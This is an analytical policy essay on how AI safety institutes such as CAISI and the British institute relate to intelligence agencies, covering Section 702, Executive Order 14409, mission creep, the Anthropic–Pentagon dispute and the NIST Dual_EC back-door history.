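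Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection did not stop. The law keeps existing court approvals and directives in force until they expire, and in March the court had reportedly approved another year of collection. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter surveillance law, therefore expects collection to remain lawful until March 2027. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner feared companies would stop cooperating without the law's protection from lawsuits, and that Representative Jim Himes said no court had tested the theory behind continued collection. The government's position on this point still looks strong. The Congressional Research Service points out that the protection from lawsuits continues too, that the surveillance court can hold a disobedient company in contempt, and that the court upheld directives issued under an earlier surveillance law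 after that law had expired.

What happens after March is less certain. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Himes and Warner are pushing for renewal before the newly elected members arrive. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups oppose including it and want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' communications. That warrant requirement would not protect foreigners, who make up most of the world's chatbot users.

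If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Agencies would then have more reason to value information that others volunteer.

### What an institute would add

The table sets the existing routes beside the hypothetical one.

| Route | Who can refuse | Whose data it reaches | What the public can learn |
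|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | The judge; the company can contest it | People connected with a case | Court files, eventually, and some companies' totals |
| Emergency disclosure | The company | People connected with the danger | Some companies' totals |
| Purchase | The seller | Anyone in a broker's files | Very little |
| Section 702 | The surveillance court, for the programme as a whole; a company can challenge its directive | Foreigners abroad, and Americans in contact with them | Yearly totals of targets and of some searches |
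| Voluntary transfer through an institute | The company at the start, then the institute | Anyone in a safety file | No regular total |

The sceptic is right that an institute adds almost nothing to an agency's ability to watch someone it already suspects. The agency can get a court order or, if the person is a foreigner abroad, use Section 702, and either will produce a fuller record than a safety file would.

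The situation is different when an agency doesn't yet know whom it is looking for. A warrant normally has to describe what investigators are after, and Section 702 requires the agency to select a target. A developer's safety alerts already single out suspicious activity, and they can identify people whom no agency had thought to ask about. Suppose CAISI wants to measure how often a filter raises false alarms, and a developer sends it 2,000 alerts without removing the account numbers. An NSA specialist helping with the test notices that some of the alerts concern malware and asks for a copy. The request sounds reasonable to the CAISI staff, who have worked with the specialist for a year, so they share the alerts. The NSA now has a list of suspects, most of them probably innocent, that it could hardly have obtained through a legal order.

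The Stored Communications Act might have stopped the developer from sending those account numbers to CAISI, but it would not stop CAISI from passing them on, because the Act binds companies that provide services to the public and CAISI isn't one. Once CAISI has information, whether it arrived lawfully or by mistake, the weaker rules of the Privacy Act govern any further sharing.

Habit matters here as much as law. A company's lawyers read an intelligence agency's demand closely and sometimes fight it, but a file for the safety institute is more likely to pass from one engineer to another under a long-standing agreement. Each transfer makes the next one easier to approve. This can happen without bad intentions, and the people involved may well believe, correctly, that they are making a product safer.

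An institute's staff would also understand the data. A safety score of 0.83 means little to someone who doesn't know which filter produced it, what the filter screens for or how often the developer has changed it. People who test a company's safeguards learn these things, and they can also learn how long the company keeps its logs and how it links chats to accounts. They could share this knowledge without sharing anyone's data. An agency that knew exactly which records a developer kept could write a far more precise directive under Section 702, and no privacy law would apply to the conversation in which it learned about those records. I think staff are more likely to share this kind of knowledge than to hand over chats in secret.

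This route would also be harder to see. The government publishes yearly figures for Section 702, and some companies count the orders they receive. A voluntary transfer between two public bodies involves no order for a company to count and no judge to report it. The person concerned would be unlikely to learn of it.

### Would existing checks stop misuse?

History gives some reason for pessimism. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center reminded Congress in testimony that it had passed FISA in 1978 after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents.

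The best evidence on the other side, that rules can restrain an agency, comes from the FBI. Its searches of Section 702 data for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, while the rules became stricter and Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law. They rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, an increase the official report describes as slight. One member of the House said in June 2026 that the FBI had no idea how many such searches it had run, according to California Insider. Even if the count is imperfect, a fall of that size suggests that rules can change an agency's behaviour when someone is required to count the searches. No one is required to count voluntary transfers from an institute, and oversight bodies also have weaknesses.

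AI companies can't lawfully ignore a valid order, but they can refuse to share anything voluntarily, so their refusal ought to be a strong check on surveillance through an institute in particular. However, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that refusing can harm a company.

Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems. The department cancelled its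 contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

The Pentagon denied wanting the surveillance that Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)". But according to press reporting quoted by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, the Pentagon sought permission to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Both accounts could be accurate if the government regards buying such data as lawful, because it could then analyse the data without doing anything it would call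 illegal surveillance.

The courts are divided. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the department's designation of Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to supply a critical system while keeping control over its lawful military uses. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the department, by two votes to one, on an exclusion made under a different statute. That exclusion still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because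 the full court has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute concerned what the military could do with a model, and nobody asked Anthropic for its users' chats. But a company deciding whether to grant a "voluntary" request for data will remember what happened to a supplier that refused the government. The appeals court, in an April order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. Still, Anthropic survived, and Defense One reported that the NSA kept using its Mythos model under special arrangements. Anthropic's refusal also had limits. According to reporting that Restore the Fourth quotes, the company was willing to let the NSA use its technology on material collected under FISA, which includes Americans' communications.

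One company's refusal also leaves the government free to ask another. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and announced further limits on 2 March after criticism. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the added contract language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. This closes part of the gap that worried Anthropic. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

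These limits are narrower than they appear. The contract language that OpenAI published forbids "deliberate" tracking, but an agency can collect Americans' messages incidentally while targeting a foreigner. The assurance about the NSA appears only in OpenAI's description of what the department had affirmed, not in the published contract language. Jack Poulson found that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, a military body whose commander has also led the NSA. That contract doesn't breach the limit, since Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency, but it shows how close permitted work can come to that limit.

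Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) added that the government could change the policies on which the contract relies. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed. Outsiders have had trouble checking these claims. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a contract document, released after a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI maintains that the document was a draft and that the company rejected the clause.

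In July OpenAI broadened its position by publishing principles for all its national security partnerships. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, summarises them as prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and applying to the existing Pentagon work, but its summary mentions no separate limit on the NSA. In August OpenAI promised tools and training for the bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. The NSA was holding talks with the leading developers that month. Whether OpenAI's March assurance still holds after those talks depends on agreements that the public can't read. The assurance never covered the records that OpenAI might give to a safety institute.

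## When a civilian safety mandate becomes a security mandate

An AI institute could keep all user data away from the intelligence agencies and still end up working mainly for them. Each year, its staff might shift a little more of their time to the dangers that worry those agencies. Critics call this mission creep, but they also use the phrase for changes that a government has publicly announced, which are a different problem.

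### What counts as mission creep

Scholars have mostly studied this kind of change as "function creep". Although hundreds of publications a year were using the term, the law scholar Koops (2021) pointed out in *The concept of function creep* that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data.

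A system can take on a different kind of job without people noticing if each step looks like slightly more of the job they accepted. People can then reasonably contest the result, because they never had the debate that a new job deserved. For example, a city might install cameras to collect road tolls, then let the police check them after a murder, later after burglaries, and eventually all the time. Each extension is small, but the city now has a system for tracking drivers.

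For an institute, as opposed to a data system, mission creep means that its work gradually grows beyond its agreed purpose without anyone openly deciding to change that purpose.

An institute's mandate changes when a minister openly gives it a new purpose, as Lutnick did in his June 2025 statement pointing CAISI towards cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. People may think the new purpose unwise, but they know what it is and whom to blame. An institute that does more of the work it already had is growing, as CAISI did when it went from agreements with two developers to agreements with five. Capture means that another agency decides what the institute does, regardless of its founding documents. If the NSA chose which models to test and approved the findings, an institute could run the same hacking tests as before and still have lost its independence.

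An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that definitions like Koops's treat creep as an exception, when algorithmic systems are built to take on new functions. The objection has some force here, because a test of how well a model breaks into networks is useful, unaltered, both to someone trying to make the model safer and to someone choosing a weapon. But if every new use counts as creep, the word no longer distinguishes a secret drift from a decision that voters could have opposed.

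Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. What was the body's stated purpose?
2. What changed in its work?
3. Who decided on the change?
4. Could the public contest it?

A change is not mission creep, however large, if the answer to the third question is a named official and a published document, but it probably is if the answer is "nobody in particular". The fourth question matters even for decisions made openly, because people need enough information to object and somewhere to take the objection, such as a legislature or a court.

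### How an institute can drift towards security work

An institute's mission can drift through a series of sensible staffing decisions. Imagine an institute with 40 testers, ten each on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI, and discrimination. An intelligence agency lends it ten cyber specialists and a secure room. Over the next three years, five people leave the discrimination team. Projects in the secure room have deadlines, so the director fills each vacancy with someone cleared to work there.

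The institute now has 50 testers. Half of them work on cyberattacks, up from a quarter, and the share working on discrimination has fallen from a quarter to a tenth, although nobody decided that discrimination mattered less. The agency has also gained some influence, because it could take its ten specialists back. A director who knows this may hesitate to publish a finding that the agency dislikes. An agency can also gain this kind of influence by paying for some projects and not others.

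An outsider would need yearly figures on how much staff time goes to each subject to run this calculation on a real institute. The available information about CAISI is more general. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, which shows cooperation but not dependence.

Classified threat reports can also set an institute's priorities. A tester who has read a secret report on foreign hackers can't explain to an uncleared colleague why hacking tests should come first. The report may well be right, but uncleared colleagues can't challenge it as they could the evidence for doing more work on discrimination. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), contributor Steven Tiell makes a similar complaint about secret tests of AI models.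 He says Congress, state governments and hospitals will have to act on assessments that they can't check.

An institute with a security mandate is most likely to neglect harms that no adversary causes. A model that marks down job applicants with foreign names could hurt many people, but no hacking test would detect the bias, and it would never cause a sudden emergency that demanded a minister's attention. Other public bodies deal with discrimination, so the problem would not necessarily go unaddressed if the institute dropped it. But those bodies usually see a product after people have complained about it, while an institute can test a model before its release. Congress could assign this work by law. The Congressional Research Service notes that one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

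### The fight over who tests

By May 2026 the US government was divided over who should test new AI models. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in The Washington Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that Commerce Department officials were resisting a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role. One person called the dispute a "knife fight". The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees America's intelligence agencies.

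According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models to such a centre and that other countries would regard its tests as a weapon. CAISI had just announced its May agreements with developers. Within days, its staff were told, without explanation, to take the announcement off NIST's website. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) repeats the Post's explanation that the reason was "sensitivity" at the White House.

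Trump was due to sign an order settling the matter on 21 May, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and worried about competition with China. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes a draft that would have given the government 90 days with each new model and put the NSA in charge of classified evaluations. NIST would have helped define which models the scheme covered.

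*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the final order largely similar to a leaked draft, except that a 90-day period had become 30 days. The Next Web instead describes a draft that would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required reports from the leading developers. The two may have seen different drafts. If The Next Web is right, someone removed CAISI's mandate before the president signed the order, and the public doesn't know who.

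### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack.

The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Federal Register wording leaves some doubt about whether the director also decides that a particular model has crossed it, but Horizon and Defense One both read it that way. The agencies designing the benchmark must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. When the NSA's director makes the determination, he or she is to consult two White House advisers, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. NIST is not on that list, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

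Four weeks before the order, NIST had described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. The order set up what Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser who expects companies to be unsure which agency to deal with, calls a parallel track. A companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives the Commerce Department no task, although the Biden memorandum it replaced had included the commerce secretary among its addressees. CAISI kept its own agreements with developers, and Horizon reports that Commerce became more central again in the following weeks. Still, part of CAISI's job had moved to another agency, which is displacement rather than mission creep because CAISI's own work had not expanded into new areas.

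Developers can volunteer a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That release is limited, so the public may wait longer. Developers and officials choose the partners together, which gives the government some say over who gets a head start in repairing their software.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licences for new models. Press accounts describe this as a prohibition, but it leaves the government's other powers untouched. Within weeks, the government used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic that forced the company to pull back its most advanced models, as Defense One (2026) reported in June. The government has since lifted the controls.

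The order has no privacy provision. It calls for protecting confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, which are mostly developers' concerns, but doesn't mention personal data. The effect of this gap is limited because the order provides for access to models rather than chats, and existing privacy statutes still apply. But a developer may show testers real examples of misuse, and the order has no rule about removing names from them.

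NSPM-11 addresses civil liberties by forbidding national security bodies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and holding agency heads responsible. The ban adds little because unlawful surveillance was already illegal, and neither document gives anyone a right to sue over a breach.

Officials finished the framework detailing the 30-day scheme by the 1 August deadline. Three days later they told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

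### The NSA as tester, user and attacker

General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, also commands US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, and is responsible for the security of classified and military networks. Rudd's fourth post is chief of the Central Security Service, which links the NSA with the armed forces' own codebreakers. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before taking office, Rudd promised to balance these roles. The June order added the power over covered models to them.

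Suppose a developer gives the NSA a new model for 30 days, and the agency discovers that the model can break into a popular brand of router. A safety tester would warn the developer and the router's manufacturer at once. The people who defend military networks would want the same, because their offices may use the router. But the people who spy on foreign networks might prefer that the manufacturer never found out. The United States decides whether to disclose such flaws through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the Commerce Department takes part. That process covers the router's flaw but not what to tell the public about the model.

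Testing for defence also produces knowledge that can be used for attack. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, expects the classified benchmark to show the government the upper limit of each model's offensive ability before anyone else can use it. Roberts calls this a significant intelligence advantage and expects it to influence how the United States both attacks and defends.

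The NSA is already a substantial user. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) relays an anonymously sourced report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt Mythos for intelligence purposes. It is unconfirmed whether the agency uses Mythos in attacks. In September, Defense One (2026) reported that an official expected analysts to soon use AI to assess scattered pieces of information, a task that now takes them days or weeks.

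An agency that relies on a model may judge it too leniently. When the export controls hit Anthropic in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. This gave the NSA a practical reason to want the model back, regardless of how dangerous it was. A purely civilian tester would not have had that interest, but it might have taken longer to understand what the model could do.

Kosiba said in August that the NSA wanted "access to all the models". Defense One pointed out that access could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the testing scheme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

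The word "all" is still revealing. The order's scheme covers models that are unusually good at hacking, and an agency doesn't need to test other models for that danger once it knows they fall below the threshold. It might want them as a customer. NSPM-11 openly encourages this, telling national security bodies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". So the NSA's wish for more models isn't mission creep, but it would be mission creep if a model that a developer had lent for a 30-day safety test were used for intelligence work. The order does call for limits on use, but they would be in the unpublished framework.

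The same memorandum directs the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises and help with guarding data centres and vetting staff. One agency could therefore help vet a company's staff, buy its model, and rule on whether that model is dangerous, which would give the company good reason to stay on friendly terms with the agency.

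Contracts can separate some of these roles. In May, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a classified agreement between the NSA and Anthropic would bar the agency from using Anthropic's model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted the agreement to serve as a template for other companies. That would be a real limit, but it would protect only Americans, who would have to trust the officials' account of it.

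### The Super Intelligence Force

Cairncross didn't get an evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence in June, but the director had a larger role by October. On 4 October Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Trump's former chief AI adviser, David Sacks. Neither account names anyone from the Commerce Department.

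The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its members adopted a charter that gave them until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and "model control and accountability". Discrimination isn't on that list, though the last heading is vague enough to include it. According to a White House account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

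Michael is to build a system through which developers report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This system may affect civil liberties more than any of the Force's other work, because incident records can contain outsiders' personal data and a Pentagon official, rather than a civilian institute, would design how they are reported. How much personal data the reports will include depends on rules that have not appeared. The Force's leaders have already warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", which gives companies another reason to send logs unedited.

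Some evidence weighs against seeing the Force as a takeover by spies. Clayton, a lawyer, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Ferguson's agency protects consumers, and Trump's announcement promised to consult public interest groups and religious organisations. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the Force as concentrating on how existing law can make companies behave responsibly, which is closer to a regulator's approach than a spy's. Little about the Force's work has become public since October, and its conclusions are not due for another two months.

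### Britain's change of name

The British government announced its institute's shift to security just as openly. When Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute's 2023 founding paper had included AI's effects on society in its work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope.

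Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. His claim has some merit, since the institute's testers had studied cyberattacks and dangerous chemistry from the start, and its May 2025 research agenda still included AI's influence on people and society. The critics' complaint is stronger on bias, which the government had told the institute not to concentrate on.

The institute may also have begun to supply AI to intelligence agencies, a less visible change that may matter more. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that British agencies have access to Mythos through the institute, and attributed the claim to the agencies themselves. The agencies may only have been helping the institute test the model. But if they were using it for their own work, a body the government founded to test AI had taken on a second role that no minister had announced.

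### What the test shows, and how defenders reply

| Case | Stated purpose | What changed | Who decided | Could the public contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's new tasks, 2025 | Safety, security and testing of AI | Closer focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers | The commerce secretary, openly | Yes, once the decision was out |
| British institute's new name, 2025 | Safety of advanced AI, including effects on society | Bias no longer a focus | Ministers, openly | Yes, in Parliament and the press, once the decision was out |
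| Executive Order 14409 | CAISI as industry's main contact for testing | The NSA gained the main say on hacking ability | The president, openly | The order, yes; the benchmark and framework, hardly |
| NSA access to models | Safety testing and, separately, equipping its staff | The agency wants every model | The president authorised both purposes; the agency arranges the details | Barely, because the terms are secret |
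| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating federal work on AI | An intelligence chief leads, and a Pentagon official designs incident reporting | The president, openly | Partly; its conclusions are still to come |
| British agencies' reported access to Mythos | Testing models for safety | The institute may also supply them | Unknown | No, because nobody announced it |

Only the last case looks much like mission creep, and the evidence for it is one sentence in a news report. Defenders of the American changes are therefore right that people with the authority to make these decisions made them publicly. Anyone can read the June order, and Congress can overrule it.

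But a public order can create a private process, and the mission could expand within it. The NSA's director could lower the threshold for covered models a little each year, until it covered ordinary models with modest hacking ability. Each change might seem prudent, and outsiders couldn't see the trend because the benchmark is classified. In June, the Office of Senator Budd raised a reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its findings. That instruction would make mission creep harder to spot there too.

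Defenders also point to the NSA's rare expertise. By Senator Mark Warner's account, Rudd said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Few civilian bodies could have run that experiment. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council thinks the order is well balanced because it combines classified testing with protection for companies' secrets and avoids a licensing system that would slow companies down. Uren accepts that intelligence agencies should take part, but points out that the NSA has no special knowledge of biological or chemical weapons, and that AI affects the whole economy. The NSA's hacking expertise is a good reason for it to run hacking tests, but a weaker reason to exclude NIST from deciding what the results mean.

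A further reply is that companies take part voluntarily. No developer is legally required to join the new scheme, and CSIS doubts that the order will change much in practice, since the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. However, in late June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a single source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first request of its kind. OpenAI released the model publicly in July, so any delay was short.

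A company weighing such a request would have known about the export controls on Anthropic and its dispute with the Pentagon. It could also have read NSPM-11, which tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system on which the military depends. Refusing a safety test would not obviously violate any of these policies, but a company with large government contracts might agree to the test rather than risk losing them.

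Even when a company consents freely, its consent resolves only its own objection. A job applicant rejected because of a model's bias has a different interest, which is whether anyone in government was testing for bias before the model was released.

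## What happened when other civilian technical bodies worked with intelligence agencies

Most of the harms critics fear from links between AI institutes and intelligence agencies are still predictions, but older partnerships have a track record. In the best-documented failure, NIST, CAISI's parent body, published a standard that probably contained an NSA back door, a hidden way to defeat the encryption that relied on it.

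### How a random-number generator can hide a back door

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from random numbers. True randomness is slow to collect, so a computer usually gathers a small amount and uses an algorithm to stretch it into a long string of random-looking digits. Anyone who can predict the string can work out the keys and read the encrypted messages.

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC) was one of these algorithms. It keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses two published constants, P and Q. In each round it combines the state with Q to produce an output, and with P to produce the next state. If P and Q are random, mathematicians believe nobody can work out the state from an output. But whoever picks the constants can instead secretly derive one from the other.

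The same trick works with small numbers. In this simplified version, every result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The designer publishes Q = 5 and P = 10, but doesn't reveal that P is Q cubed (5³ = 125, which leaves 10).
2. A user's generator has a secret state of 7. Its output is 5⁷, which leaves 17.
3. Its next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14.
4. The designer sees only the output, 17, and cubes it. The result, 4,913, also leaves 14, so the designer now has the secret state.
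5. The designer can predict that the next output will be 5¹⁴, which leaves 13, and can go on predicting every output after that.

It works because cubing 5⁷ gives the same result as raising 5³ to the seventh power. An outsider would have to find which power of 5 gives 10. That takes seconds with a divisor of 23, but no publicly known method could do the equivalent for the real constants, which were points on an elliptic curve with coordinates at least 77 digits long. The real generator also dropped 16 binary digits from each output, so the designer would have had to try about 65,000 possibilities and check them against the next output, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

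A designer can also choose the constants in a way that proves nobody knows such a shortcut. According to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), a NIST cryptographer's account of what went wrong, NIST's standard included a method for doing this, but apparently nobody ever used it.

### How Dual_EC entered the standard and left it

NIST and the NSA wrote the standard together, and the NSA supplied Dual_EC and its constants. Researchers pointed out the possible back door in 2005, before the standard was finished. NIST published the standard in 2006 anyway, with Dual_EC as one of four approved generators.

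Researchers also showed in 2006 that Dual_EC's output was slightly biased, like a weighted die. NIST could have corrected this by discarding more of each output, which would also have made the back door impractical to use. The NSA argued that the correction was unnecessary, and NIST agreed. NIST also hesitated to change the algorithm because the Defense Department was already using it. NIST let users generate their own constants, but a product had to include the NSA's to pass NIST's validation programme.

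In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at a cryptography conference about a possible back door in Dual_EC. They showed that someone who knew the hidden relation between P and Q could recover the generator's state from about 32 bytes of output. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Cryptographers noticed the warning, but Dual_EC stayed in the standard for another six years.

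On 5 September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from a draft of the revised standard and, according to Route Fifty (2014), told federal agencies to have their suppliers switch to another one. NIST completed the revision in June 2015.

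The NSA has never admitted that Dual_EC had a back door. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, who reviewed the case for NIST, thought one was "highly likely". In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting Dual_EC after researchers found the problem.

The damage is hard to measure. Long-standing suspicion among experts had kept Dual_EC from wide use, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). But more than 50 validated products included it, and the security company RSA made it the default in some versions of a popular toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

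Someone other than the NSA also exploited the design. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own Q, and in 2012 an intruder changed that constant in Juniper's code. The intruder needed to change nothing else because the rest of the back door was already there. Juniper didn't find the change until December 2015. In 2016, Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the incident and showed that whoever chose the new constant could have read traffic that the firewalls encrypted.

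### What the 2014 review recommended

NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to find out what had gone wrong. Seven outside experts examined the records and questioned the staff. Their findings appear in VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

The reviewers found NIST open about its mistakes. Its staff had known much less about elliptic curves than the NSA and had relied on the agency's expertise. One staff member told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether a back door existed, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that *could* have one. Felten concluded that NIST had acted in good faith but had failed to exercise independent judgment.

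The committee accepted that NIST might still seek the NSA's advice, but insisted that NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve outside experts, and develop standards through open competitions where possible. Federal law required NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee wanted NIST's leaders to request changes wherever the requirement hindered independent work. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the seven experts, wrote that NIST must not be subject to "any kind of coercion or veto" by the NSA.

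The concern about a veto had a basis in a 1989 agreement, which required the two agencies to review NIST's security techniques together before NIST made them public. Either agency could refer a dispute to the defence and commerce secretaries, and possibly to the president, and NIST could take no action until the dispute was resolved. A 2010 revision dropped this waiting requirement but kept the joint review.

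None of the experts wanted NIST to break off contact with the NSA, because the NSA had also improved NIST's standards. In the 1970s, for example, it strengthened part of the Data Encryption Standard. But it also pressed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break, and Felten knew of no technical reason for the change. NIST needed its own cryptographers to judge whether the NSA's advice was good.

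The NSA also had some control over the evidence. Nobody from the agency attended the reviewers' main meeting, and NIST couldn't give the reviewers its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had cleared it.

NIST promised to list NSA staff as authors when they had written part of a document, to answer public comments openly, and to require public analysis of any algorithm the NSA proposed. Kelsey thought such rules would "mostly" not be enough to prevent another Dual_EC, and that more expertise and a change in NIST's culture would matter more.

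### The NCSC, a public body inside GCHQ

Britain chose a much closer arrangement for cyber defence. The NCSC, which opened in October 2016, is part of GCHQ but has a public website, a press office and a chief executive who gives interviews. It publishes an annual review, technical analyses of malicious software, warnings about hostile states, and security advice for everyone from families to power companies. The 2025 review recorded 204 nationally significant incidents in a year, up from 89 the year before.

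Robert Hannigan, who ran GCHQ when the NCSC was set up, defended the arrangement in a 2019 paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. He argued that a separate body would have struggled to match GCHQ's technical skill and its knowledge of what attackers were doing. An NCSC analyst can learn from secret intelligence that a foreign group is targeting hospitals, then warn the hospitals without revealing the source.

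There is some independent evidence that the NCSC works. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, reported in 2019 that one NCSC tool had blocked 54.5 million fake emails in a year. Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. But these results are weak evidence that the NCSC needs to be inside GCHQ, because checking whether an email comes from a genuine government address takes no secret intelligence, and a private company, Netcraft, did much of the work of getting phishing sites taken down. Secret intelligence may well help more against hostile states, but outsiders have no figures to judge whether it does.

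Critics worry that the NCSC will shape its advice to suit GCHQ's need to read messages. In 2018 the NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, and a senior GCHQ codebreaker proposed that messaging services could quietly add an investigator to a suspect's encrypted chat. They made the proposal in public, which at least allowed others to challenge it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among the signatories of an open letter against the idea.

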